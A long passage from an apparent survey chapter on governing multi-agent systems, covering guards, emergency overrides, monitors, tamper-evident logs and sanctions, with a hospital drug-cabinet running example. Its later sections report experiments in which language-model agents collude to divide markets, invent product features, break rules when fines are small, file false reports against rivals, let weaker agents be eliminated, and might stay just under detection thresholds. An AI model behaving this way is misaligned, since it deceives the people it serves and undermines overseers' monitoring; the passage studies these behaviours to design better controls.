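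All the designs that connect to the outside world are weak at that connection. d'Inverno and colleagues treat every physical act as a message. They compare this to correspondence chess, where a move counts whether it is sent by post, email or homing pigeon. Announcing a chess move is enough to make it, but when the auctioneer in their fish market declares a sale, this triggers a bank transfer, and the money still has to arrive. Fornara and colleagues acknowledge that electronic institutions connect words such as "pay" to real payments case by case, and that real institutions also need contracts to back up these connections.

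ORA4MAS can link its boards to artefacts that control real resources, so a board could, for example, block access to the drug drawer. *Embodied Organisations in MAS Environments* (2009) extends this with rules that connect ordinary objects in the environment to the organisation's boards, so an agent could take part without understanding roles and missions. If a pharmacist agent signed an order in its usual program, such a rule could mark the goal "check" as achieved, much as a count-as rule would in a situated artificial institution. This would also make it harder for the agent to report a check without signing for it.

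In later work on law-governed interaction, *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, Minsky (2014) proposed controlling messages between a system and its environment as well as those between its components, still without looking at the components' code. In the hospital, this would cover commands to the drawer but not a nurse opening it by hand.

### Similar designs for language-model agents

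Parts of these designs have reappeared in systems for language-model agents. Shan and colleagues' system (2026) checks each write to its record much as a scene manager checks messages, and protects its table of permissions as a controller protects its agent's control state. Its permission check is simpler than AMELI's because it covers only who is writing to which part of the record, not whether the write is allowed at that stage of the work. Pierucci and colleagues (2026) use a public governance graph, which sets out states and permitted moves somewhat as a scene does.

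Language models make one part of the older designs harder to use. AMELI can match a message to an arc only if the message has a fixed format, but a language model writes prose by default. A designer can require agents to fill in a form, as Shan and colleagues do with their five fields, or use another language model to translate the prose into a formal message. The translator could make the same mistake as the dispensing agent and read "pharmacy is fine with this one" as an approval. A form with a comment field that has no official effect is therefore safer for drug orders.

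Language models also make the boards and signs easier to use. Carol's programmer had to write separate code for the obligations she would accept and those she would ignore, while a language-model agent could read an obligation in plain English and work out what to do. The designer would have less to program but would find the agent's response harder to predict. If the notice on the opioid cabinet were only text that such an agent read before making a request, it would still be a policy prompt, even though it came from the environment.

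## Preventing violations and detecting them

To uphold its approval rule, the hospital can keep the drawer locked until the order record contains an approval. This is regimentation, which makes violations impossible or without effect in the environment. Alternatively, the hospital can let the drawer open on request and follow up every release that lacked an approval. This is enforcement, which leaves violations possible but detects and responds to them. Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with introducing this distinction to research on multi-agent systems.

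### Barriers and ticket inspectors

Railways both prevent violations and detect them. A barrier keeps people without tickets off the platform, while an inspector lets everyone board and fines those who have not paid. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, combines the two methods in a small programming language. Its simulated station does not check passengers at the entrance, because that would cause queues. Anyone on the platform without a ticket commits a violation and pays €10, but the programmer has marked being on a train without a ticket as a violation that must never occur.

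When a passenger attempts an action, the software takes four steps:

1. It works out what state the action would produce.
2. It applies the count-as rules to that state to see whether it contains any violations.
3. If one of them is marked as a violation that must never occur, it refuses the action and nothing changes.
4. Otherwise it carries out the action and adds the sanctions for any other violations.

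The first three steps make up a guard, a component that checks a proposed action against a rule before the action takes effect. The table uses the example of a passenger who arrives without a ticket.

| Attempt | State it would produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the platform | On the platform, no ticket | Allowed, with a €10 fine |
| Board the train | On the train, no ticket | Refused |
| Buy a ticket | On the platform, with a ticket | Allowed |
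| Board the train | On the train, with a ticket | Allowed |

This guard also blocks any action that would lead to a state where the count-as rules contradict each other. On the ward, a mistake in writing the rules could therefore keep the drawer shut for everyone, though the nurses would soon notice.

The guard needs no information about the agent except the action it proposes, so it works equally well for a simple program and a language model. But it has to predict what the action will do. That is easy in the simulated station, where the simulation determines the effect of every action, and harder on a ward.

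A guard can block an act but cannot make an agent perform one. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the duty to return library books within two weeks as a norm that nobody can regiment. The library can refuse further loans, but it cannot make the borrower return the book. Similarly, the order-record software can suspend an order after 30 minutes but cannot make the pharmacist agent check it. The exceptions are duties that the environment can carry out itself, as when Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers take back an unused budget.

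Grossi and colleagues describe the two methods as changes to a game. Regimentation removes the forbidden move, while enforcement keeps the move but changes the payoffs so that a rational player does better by obeying. Enforcement therefore prevents violations only by agents that know the payoffs and act on them. For example, no fine would have stopped the dispensing agent that mistook a note for an approval.

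They also describe a compromise, in which the software lets an act go ahead and undoes it if the result is unacceptable. If a rule forbids rolling a six, regimenting it would mean banning all rolls of the die, but with this method players can roll freely and the software cancels any six. Databases similarly reverse an update that conflicts with another. The hospital could use the method for entries in the order record, but not for a drug that a nurse has already injected.

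### What the software can control

Noriega and colleagues offer a test for which norms a designer can regiment. The designer can regiment whatever the software itself holds, but people can only regulate what lies outside it. For example, a bank can block an overdraft but not a bad cheque.

The drawer on the ward is a physical object, but it counts as inside the environment because the software controls its lock. Designers can therefore regiment more actions by adding equipment. For example, a pump that would not run until someone had scanned the patient's wristband would bring part of the injection under the software's control too.

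The test shows only what a designer can regiment. Noriega and colleagues say that the balance between the two methods also depends on practical matters such as efficiency, ease of use, risk and liability.

### The case for blocking in high-stakes work

The argument for regimenting a high-stakes norm is that a sanction comes too late to help the victim. It depends on four premises:

- The harm is irreversible.
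- The guard can recognise the forbidden act in advance.
- The norm has no legitimate exceptions.
- Every route to the harm passes through the guard.

Whether a harm is irreversible depends partly on how quickly someone notices it. Naloxone, a drug that blocks the effect of opioids, can restore a patient's breathing after an overdose if a nurse gives it in time. An unapproved opioid release that sets off an alarm at once is less dangerous than one that an auditor finds a month later. Refusing to release a drug can also do irreversible harm, so irreversibility is a reason to block a release only where releasing the drug is the greater danger.

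Software can easily recognise a missing approval in advance by checking whether one exists. An overdose is harder to recognise because it depends on facts such as the patient's true weight. Some violations also result from a series of acts that each look harmless. Suppose a treatment needs a second infusion bag at noon that nobody has approved yet. A guard that examines only the next step will let a nurse start the first bag, and at noon the ward may have to choose between interrupting the treatment and releasing an unapproved bag. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues study guards that look a limited number of steps ahead, and warn that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice.

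The weakest premise is that there are no legitimate exceptions. For example, a nurse might find a patient barely breathing after an opioid injection. The naloxone is in the same cabinet as the opioid, and the hospital's rule is that no dose leaves the cabinet without the pharmacist agent's approval. If the pharmacist agent's server is down, the guard keeps the drawer shut as designed, and the patient dies of the kind of overdose the rule was meant to prevent.

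The hospital should exempt naloxone, but the next emergency may call for a drug that nobody thought to exempt. In *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues attribute this rigidity to regimentation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the guard refuses 10,000 requests. In ten cases the delay would kill the patient, and in five others an unchecked dose would kill the patient. If nurses cannot override the guard, it prevents five deaths and causes ten. If they can, and do so only in the ten emergencies, all fifteen patients live. If they override it every time, the five patients endangered by unchecked doses die. The benefit of an override therefore depends on how well nurses judge when to use it.

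The last premise, that every route passes through the guard, also fails easily. A nurse might borrow the drug from another ward or use what is left of another patient's dose. A stricter guard can make this worse, because people who cannot get a drug quickly from the cabinet have more reason to look elsewhere.

For an ordinary opioid order, the premises are close enough to true that the hospital should keep the drawer locked by default, but it needs some way to open it in an emergency.

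### Emergency overrides

Hospitals use "break-the-glass" access for patient records. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes it as a way for clinicians to override normal access controls in a true emergency. The clinician has to give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. Many drug cabinets also have an override that releases a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order.

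An override turns a regimented norm into an enforced one for the cases it covers. The violation becomes possible again, so the hospital relies on the log and the review to discourage misuse.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that staff use overrides often, not just in rare emergencies. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, which cites an earlier Norwegian study, staff used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The 12,298 people who did so made up about 45% of the system's users. These figures do not show how many accesses were improper, and many may have been routine work for which the normal permissions were too narrow. But reviewers could hardly examine so many cases one by one, so misuse would be hard to find.

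The evidence on drug cabinets is closer to the ward example. A 2025 review of studies, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reports that many found unnecessarily frequent overrides. One of these, by Aschenbrenner and colleagues, describes how frequent non-urgent overrides compromise patient safety by bypassing the pharmacist's check. The causes are mostly mundane, such as written procedures that did not match practice, staff who were unsure which overrides the hospital allowed, and nurses looking for a quicker way when there was a queue at the cabinet.

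These causes suggest different remedies from those for deliberate abuse. According to the review, timely prescriptions could reduce habitual overriding, and Rhodes and colleagues proposed tying each override to a medical reason. The stated reasons would also help administrators find technical problems. If nurses on the ward gave "waiting for pharmacy" as the reason for most overrides, the hospital would need to speed up pharmacy checks more than it would need nurses to be stricter.

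The hospital also has to decide who may use the override. If the dispensing agent could declare an emergency, anyone who persuaded it that a patient was dying could open the drawer. It would be safer to give this power only to a nurse on the ward, who can see the patient. The software could release a single dose, alert a human pharmacist immediately, and list the case for review the next morning.

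The log will have little effect unless someone reviews it. In a 2022 hospital trial, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, staff whom nobody challenged kept opening records without authorisation, while an email after the first offence was 95% effective in preventing another. The trial was not randomised and covered a single medical centre, but emails are so cheap that a hospital could reasonably try them anyway. Reviewers can also neglect their work. Grossi and colleagues point out that an enforcer can choose whether to do its duty, so it needs norms of its own. The hospital might set a deadline for each review and have the software report any that are overdue.

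### What a monitor can establish

Enforcement and reviews of overrides both depend on a monitor, the component that observes events and determines whether an agent has fulfilled or violated a norm. Much of the older research assumed that monitors observe every event. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) works out what follows when they miss some.

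They represent what happens in a system as a run, a complete sequence of states. If the actual run is r, the monitor's observations leave it with a set of possible runs, m(r). The monitor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- It reports a violation if every run in m(r) violates the norm.
- It reports compliance if every run in m(r) complies.
- It is undecided if some of the runs violate the norm and others comply.

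Suppose the ward has two open orders for the same opioid, only one of them approved. The cabinet's log records that the drawer opened at 10:20 but not for which order. The dispensing agent could have released either the approved dose or the unapproved one, so the monitor can't determine whether a violation occurred. It could if the log included the order number.

A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation. Bulling and colleagues show that a monitor is always sound if it never excludes the actual run from the set of possible runs, because if every run in that set violates the norm, the actual run does too. Such a monitor can still miss violations if its observations are too coarse. A false alarm can occur only if a monitor wrongly excludes the actual run, for instance because a noisy camera registers something that never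 happened.

Monitors that each miss some violations can together detect all of them. In the paper's example, two cars approach a bottleneck from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be in the bottleneck at the same time. A monitor that checks only whether the left car comes out before the right one catches a left car that pushes ahead, but misses the violation if both cars enter and leave together. The left car can break the norm by entering while the right car is waiting, while the right car is inside, or at the same moment as the right car. Three monitors, one for each case, catch every violation when the system combines their observations.

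A monitor in the hospital similarly needs both the cabinet's record of when the drawer opened and the order record showing when the pharmacist agent approved the order. The two clocks also have to agree. If the cabinet's clock runs five minutes slow, the monitor may wrongly report that a nurse took the dose before the approval.

Bulling and colleagues also prove that checking whether a set of monitors is enough to detect violations of a norm is PSPACE-complete, so known methods may take exponentially long in the worst case. That could be a problem for a city's traffic system but is unlikely to be one for a single drug cabinet. Their results are mathematical, and they did not measure how often real monitors make mistakes.

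When better sensors are too expensive, the designer can change the norm instead. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) show how to replace a norm with the closest one that a given monitor can check without error. In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. The replacement norm forbids 80 mph, so the system never punishes an innocent driver but misses everyone who drives at 70. Any other replacement that the camera can check without error, and that never punishes the innocent, misses at least as many violations.

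This choice makes sense for fines, where the main concern is to avoid punishing people unfairly. A guard on a dangerous act should usually do the opposite and refuse anything that might be a violation. Precise observation then matters even more. The camera in the example cannot confirm that any car is driving at 60, so a barrier that admitted only cars known to obey the limit would stop them all. Likewise, a drawer that opened only when the patient's weight was known with certainty might never open.

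Even a low false-alarm rate can make a monitor useless when violations are rare. Suppose one release in 1,000 lacks an approval, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers will have to check about ten approved releases for every real violation, and after some weeks they may stop checking carefully. In high-stakes work, it is probably best to treat "undecided" as a separate verdict and have a person settle those cases, as long as there are few enough to examine properly.

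### Records that people can add to but not alter

Monitors and reviewers rely on records, and someone who has misused an override has a reason to change the entry that shows it. The hospital therefore needs an append-only record, where people can add entries but not change or delete them. They correct a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the incorrect one.

Access controls can stop ordinary users from editing old entries, but an administrator might get around them. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The software calculates a hash for each entry, the kind of short code that law-governed interaction uses to compare laws. It calculates the code for entry n as

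hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where eₙ is the text of the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 57 records an override at 02:10, and someone changes it to an ordinary approved release. The text of entry 57 no longer matches its code. If the culprit recalculates that code, it no longer fits entry 58, and so on to the end of the record.

An administrator who controls the whole file could recalculate all the later codes or delete the last few entries. To guard against this, the software can send the latest code to an outside organisation every hour. A rewritten record will not match the code that the organisation holds. The code does not reveal what the entries say, so the organisation doesn't need to see any patient data. Entries added since the last hourly message remain vulnerable. The chain also exposes changes without repairing them, so the hospital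 needs copies of the record elsewhere.

A hash chain protects whatever people have written, including a nurse's false reason for an override. It cannot reveal events that nobody entered, such as a dose taken from an open shelf. To find those, the hospital has to compare the record with something outside it, for instance by counting the ampoules in the cabinet at the end of every shift.

### A water right sold twice

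A simulated market for water rights shows how regimentation and monitoring can both fail. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, built the market, called mWater, with the ISLANDER and AMELI software described earlier. It is a somewhat idealised version of Spanish rules, under which people who hold the right to use water can transfer it to others. Four of its rules matter here:

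- Users may draw water only if they own the right to it or have a transfer agreement.
- The parties must register each agreement within 15 days of signing it and wait for the river basin authority to approve it.
- The parties start the registration themselves, voluntarily.
- Any user may start a grievance procedure when a conflict arises.

Criado and colleagues then describe how a seller can exploit these rules:

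1. User A sells a water right to user B for a certain period. Neither of them registers the agreement.
2. A sells the same right to user C for a period that overlaps with B's. C registers this agreement and the authority approves it.
3. When C's period begins, C finds no water at the transfer point, because B is using it.
4. C starts a grievance procedure and chooses arbitration. B presents the first agreement in its defence.
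5. The jury finds that A and B failed to register their agreement and that A sold the same right twice. It imposes sanctions on both.

AMELI's governors blocked none of this, because each step was a valid move in the market. The platform cannot force an agent to enter a scene, and the designers used this to keep registration voluntary. The market checks the 15-day limit only when someone comes to register an agreement.

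Criado and colleagues conclude that some violations happen outside the institution and are detected only when agents come into conflict. This is true of pumping water, which B can do without sending any message through AMELI. The conclusion is less convincing for the double sale, because A and B made their agreement at a trading table inside the market, and the platform has a tool that tracks all interactions. The software could have reserved the right as soon as A sold it to B and refused the overlapping sale to C. A timer that started at signing, like the one in the pharmacist norm, could have reported the missing registration after 15 days.

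The market lacked these safeguards largely because it reproduced the rules it was simulating. Criado and colleagues say such double sales happen in Spain, where nobody can monitor all the negotiations between water users. The safeguards would also have covered only sales inside the market, so two farmers could still make a private deal, and a buyer could still take more water than agreed. To regiment the use of water, the basin authority would need valves that open only for approved transfers, like the lock on the drug cabinet.

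The grievance procedure relies on the injured party to detect the violation. This can work for matters that no sensor covers, but the market has to know who its members are to summon them, and the victim has to notice the harm and connect it to a breach. C could do this because the water was missing and the market had published no agreement that entitled B to it.

Criado and colleagues ran the scenario on AMELI with three agents, which shows that the software can handle a dispute from complaint to sanction. They call their solution incomplete because it still needs methods for arbitration, for presenting arguments and for judging whom to trust. A similar procedure would be of limited use on the ward, because a sedated patient cannot tell that a dose went unchecked and a family may never learn that it had reason to complain.

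## Sanctions and their effects on agents

A sanction, the consequence attached to a violation, can work by deterrence or containment. Suppose an audit finds that the pharmacist agent signed an order without comparing the dose with the patient's kidney results. The hospital could fine the vendor, which may deter it from letting this happen again. It could also suspend the agent, which then can't approve any more orders whether or not its behaviour changes. Deterrence is less certain because it depends on how the party being sanctioned responds.

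### The deterrence condition

Suppose the vendor saves €20 whenever its agent skips the comparison, and cares only about its own payoff. Let g be this gain, p the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, and L the loss that the sanction causes. Skipping the comparison then brings the vendor g − pL on average, and making it brings 0. The vendor gains nothing by skipping if g − pL ≤ 0, which gives the deterrence condition:

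pL ≥ g

The loss must be at least 20 / 0.25 = €80 if the hospital catches a quarter of the violations, and at least €200 if it catches one in ten. A fine of €100 would be enough in the first case, but in the second it would cost the vendor an average of only €10 per skipped comparison, leaving a profit of €10.

L includes everything the vendor loses, such as the fine and the fees it would have earned during a suspension. p covers every step from the violation to the sanction. If nurses notice half of the lapses and the hospital can prove half of those, p is 0.25.

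Very large fines cannot fully make up for rare audits, even though the condition seems to favour this cheaper arrangement, because a vendor cannot lose more than it has and audits sometimes penalise innocent vendors. If a vendor whose agent made the comparison still faces the sanction with probability q, the expected payoff from complying is −qL instead of 0, and the condition becomes (p − q)L ≥ g. With q = 0.05, the necessary loss rises from €80 to €100 when p is 0.25, and from €200 to €400 when p is 0.10. In the second case, an honest vendor would lose an average of €20 per order, as much as a dishonest one saves by cheating, and might stop serving the hospital.

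In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested penalties for dishonesty in a simulated market where language-model agents write product listings and often invent features. The platform sees only complaints, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Under a flat penalty on complaints, honest sellers lost 9% of their sales. The researchers' own penalty ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, and honest sellers lost no sales under it. It is also up to 4.6 times as heavy for sellers with the best reputations, because the simulation assumes that buyers check trusted sellers less closely.

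### What the condition assumes about the agent

The condition predicts behaviour only if the decision-maker has a rough idea of p and L, weighs them against the gain, and values what the sanction takes away. A company comes fairly close to meeting these requirements, but a language-model agent may not.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required them to use certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. When the instructions presented the rule as a requirement and didn't mention a fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it again complied every time.

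The small fine could deter a payoff-maximiser only if detection were certain, so the condition explains why the large fine worked better, but not why the model complied when there was no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Five of the twelve models complied every time, whether there was no fine or a small one. Announcing a small fine may therefore have no effect or may reduce compliance, depending on the model.

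An agent also has to connect the loss with what it did. Yang and colleagues found that when merchants received only a general prompt to reflect, adding the reputation penalty made almost no difference to how often they invented features. Merchants invented far fewer when the penalty was followed by a short note telling them to reconsider what might have caused their score to fall. When they also kept the lesson in memory, the invented share of the features they added fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without that memory, they began inventing features again once their reputation recovered. No group received this note without a penalty, so the wording of the note may explain much of the reduction.

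Finally, an agent may want something that the sanction doesn't affect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents, all based on a Grok model, that could report one another's crimes. Intimidating someone gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes. In one version, a signed record of all actions proved every genuine report, so the expected loss was about 69 points. In another, witnesses proved about half of the reports of intimidation, so the expected loss was about 34. Both losses were smaller than the gain. To meet the deterrence condition, the penalty for a proven report would have had to be about 240 points with the signed record and about 500 with witnesses.

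Higher penalties would probably not have stopped the main offender, an agent called Anchor whose profile instructed it to create conflict. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The other nine agents may have responded to the risk of sanctions, since they committed 28 crimes in the version with witnesses and 11 in the version with the record. The prompts also stated how certain proof was, so this difference could come from the statement, the proof or both.

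For an agent like Anchor, containment is the only effective sanction. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, makes the same point about agents without memory. Such an agent can't learn from a suspension, but it does no damage while suspended, and a notice to its operator may lead someone to repair it. The hospital can therefore suspend the agent and fine the vendor, so that each sanction is aimed at whoever can respond to it.

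### Sanctions that rely on other agents

Letting agents report one another is an easy way to raise p, but agents can also use reports to harm each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half of the agents in each simulation tended to break the rules. At first, any agent that was reported was immediately removed. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, rule-breakers filed false reports against their competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some of these rule-breakers had been trained on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with reporting.

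Ye and Steinhardt then gave every agent a reliability score. The software checks an accusation only once the scores of the agents behind it add up to a threshold, and each false report costs its author more than the last. With v accurate reports, f false ones and a penalty factor of 3, the score is:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Under this method, a new agent starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. No method was best in all twelve combinations of simulation and type of rule-breaker, but this one came first or second in eleven. A harsher method, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, did best in several of the most hostile settings. In one setting it did worse than chance, partly because it removed honest agents for a single mistake.

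Reporting can also harm honest agents. In the simulated town, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) found that a system of costly sanctions performed worst of the market mechanisms tested, because each agent left enforcement to others. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting agents pay to punish others in a game about contributing to a common fund did not increase cooperation at any model size. The hospital should probably treat agents' reports as a supplement and leave routine detection to a monitor that does not compete with any agent.

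### Graduated sanctions and ways back

Ostrom, who studied shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, recommends graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated violations. This limits the harm from false accusations, because the first sanction is mild and the heavier ones follow several independent findings, which are less likely to be wrong than one. On the ward, a first late check might lead to a warning, a third to human review of all the agent's approvals, and a fifth to suspension. If the agent approved ten times the safe dose, the hospital should suspend it immediately, since containing the danger matters more than being lenient about a first offence.

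An agent also needs a way to regain good standing. If a fined agent owes the same amount whether or not it reforms, its next violation adds no further loss, so L is zero and the fine no longer deters. The hospital could let a suspended agent return after it passes a test on invented orders, and could end the extra reviews after a month without late checks.

### A market that fines collusion

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion*, tested a system of this kind in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. The firms could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices,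 quantities and profits, and kept notes between rounds. In earlier research by Lin and colleagues, agents in such a market had divided it between them, each taking over one product.

The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing it with a market where each firm maximises its own profit independently. They measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. With these costs, firms that compete independently would put about 64% of their output into their cheaper product. A run is graded severe on specialisation alone once a firm puts more than about 84% of its output into one product.

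The institution was a public governance graph with four main states, and its rules followed the institutional grammar described earlier.

| State | Effect on the firm | Way back to active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warned | A public notice, but no cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | A loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | A clean record, or a credit followed by a short period of rehabilitation |
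| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

Evidence led to a sanction in five steps:

1. A detection program applied fixed thresholds to the public market data. It looked for firms that changed output together, firms whose output stayed unusually similar, dominance of one product, and specialisation.
2. When the data crossed the thresholds, the program opened a case that cited the evidence and the rule.
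3. A published procedure chose a move on the graph, such as from "warned" to "fined".
4. A second program checked that the graph allowed the move and that any waiting period had passed. It then applied the sanction and recorded it in an append-only log.
5. In the next round, each firm received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

Firms could earn a credit with two rounds of recovery and spend it to lower their fine by one level. Credits expired after ten rounds, and a firm could hold at most three.

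The experiment compared this institution with two other regimes. In one, firms had no rules against collusion. In the other, a policy prompt prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the others. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of the six pairings.

| Result | No rules | Policy prompt | Institution |
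|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. If it had no effect, the mean tier would move in the same direction in all six only about 3% of the time. The policy prompt did not reliably lower the mean tier, which fell in four pairings and rose in two.

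The threat of sanctions alone did not stop the firms from breaking the rules. Across the 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 runs had at least one enforcement action. If every firm had known the risks and satisfied the deterrence condition from the start, there would have been hardly any violations to punish. But the firms may not have had enough information to calculate the risks. In the sample notices, a firm under review learns only that penalties may follow, and the rate appears once the firm is in the penalised state. The firms probably changed their behaviour more in response to warnings and fines than by calculating in advance.

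It is also unclear how much the fines contributed. The notices contained repeated instructions to "diversify across commodities" and avoid dividing the market, which were more specific and timely than the fixed policy prompt. Firms also received credits and could see their rival's status. The experiment compares this whole package with the other regimes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' study hardly responded to a penalty without an explanatory note, so the notices may have been essential here too. Testing a regime with notices but no fines, and another with fines but no notices, would help to separate their effects.

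*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that researchers cannot tell from market outcomes whether firms enforce a cartel by punishing those that leave it. Researchers have to make one firm deviate in a copy of the market and observe how its rivals respond. The Cournot results in the collusion tier therefore show that markets became less divided, but they are weaker evidence of why the markets had been divided.

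Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. The same kinds of measures triggered the sanctions and determined a firm's tier, so a firm that learned to avoid detection would also be placed in a better tier. The thresholds left some room for this. To regain good standing, a firm needed a concentration index (the sum of the firms' squared market shares) of at most 0.65. A split of 77% to 23% meets that limit, although independent competition would produce about 64% to 36%.

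### Who loses when a group fails

In the Cournot market, sanctions followed evidence of collusion. Some systems instead impose a loss after a group fails, for example by shutting down one agent or cutting its budget, without establishing who was at fault. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) studied how the choice of who bears this loss affects the group.

Three agents share 12 units of resources and have up to three rounds to bring a common fund up to a required amount. Each agent's goal is to survive and finish with many resources, and contributions are not returned. If the fund is still short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated. Four of the five rules also eliminate one agent after each earlier round in which the fund falls short. The test covered 228 contexts, combining 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 required amounts. Seven groups of agents, each based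 on a different model, played the game in every context under every rule, for a total of 33,924 games.

| Who loses after a failed round | How the rule can go wrong | Agents eliminated, lowest to highest by model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | Each agent waits for the others to pay | 0–41% |
| One agent at random | Paying does not protect the agent that pays | 9–40% |
| One agent chosen by vote | Agents keep their resources to bargain with | 8–76% |
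| The poorest agent | The others hold back and let it go | 15–71% |
| The richest agent | Agents try not to be the richest | 9–58% |

Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund requires 10. The two richer agents could pay the whole amount. Under the rule that eliminates the poorest agent, they can instead pay nothing in the first round, let that agent be eliminated, and meet the requirement later. This leaves them no richer than if they had paid at once, but it removes a competitor.

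Changing only the rule shifted the average share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for all seven models. Gemini 3 Pro did best when the richest agent lost, with 9% of agents eliminated, compared with 41% when nobody lost until the end. The pattern was reversed for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% eliminated under the first rule and none under the second. The rule that eliminated the poorest agent was not clearly the safest for any model in any context.

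Chen then tested whether it mattered that the prompt stated who would lose, using only GPT-5.1 in 17 of the contexts. In single-round games, the poorest agent was the victim in 81% of games when the prompt stated that the poorest would lose. When Chen deleted that sentence but left the rule unchanged, the figure fell to 22%, and average contributions rose from 29% to 129% of the required amount.

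Chen concludes that naming the loser, rather than the payoffs, drives the targeting. The payoffs were the same with or without the sentence naming the loser, but agents that didn't see it knew less about them. An agent that doesn't know who will lose cannot safely hold back, so even a purely calculating agent would behave differently without that sentence. The test shows that telling agents who will lose can be dangerous, but not whether the word "poorest" draws their attention or simply gives them information they can use.

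Keeping the rule secret offered only brief protection. In games with up to three rounds, agents could see who was eliminated and infer the rule, and the poorest agent was the victim in 65% of games even without the sentence stating the rule. Secrecy also raised the share of agents eliminated under the rule against the richest by 29 percentage points, because the richest agent no longer knew that it should pay to save itself.

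### Attaching the loss to the conduct

The two experiments suggest that designers should work out how agents could most easily avoid each sanction. A firm in the Cournot market could avoid a fine by diversifying its output, which was the institution's aim. An agent facing elimination as the poorest could avoid it by making sure that another agent was poorer, so the threat of elimination does not clearly encourage the right behaviour.

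Even the Cournot rules leave a firm some room to shift the loss to its rival. If one firm stops making a product, the other has the whole market for it, so a firm could raise its rival's concentration without the rival changing anything. The ward could have a similar problem if two pharmacist agents shared a queue and the hospital suspended the one with more late checks. One agent could take the quick orders and leave the slow ones to the other. To prevent this, the software could assign each order to one agent on entry, balance the slow orders between them, and sanction an agent only for late checks on its own orders.

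This also helps to reconcile the public rules of the Cournot experiment with the danger of naming a loser. To avoid a sanction, agents need to know which conduct leads to it, and they can learn this from a rule such as "An agent that misses three deadlines loses its role." But if the rule is "If the queue is not empty by midnight, the slowest agent loses its role," the other agents learn which agent to sacrifice.

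The hospital should also test its sanctions on the models it uses, since the same fine or loss rule had different effects on different models. Chen recommends repeating such tests whenever the model, the prompt or the rule changes. Repeating them is easier if the sanctions are separate from the norms. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends the norm language NPL to separate the two. The hospital could then replace a fine with a suspension without changing the 30-minute deadline.

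In the Cournot runs with sanctions, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. This delay is acceptable for lapses that the hospital can tolerate more than once, such as late checks and missing explanations for overrides, but not for unchecked doses.

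## Rules in the environment compared with instructions to agents

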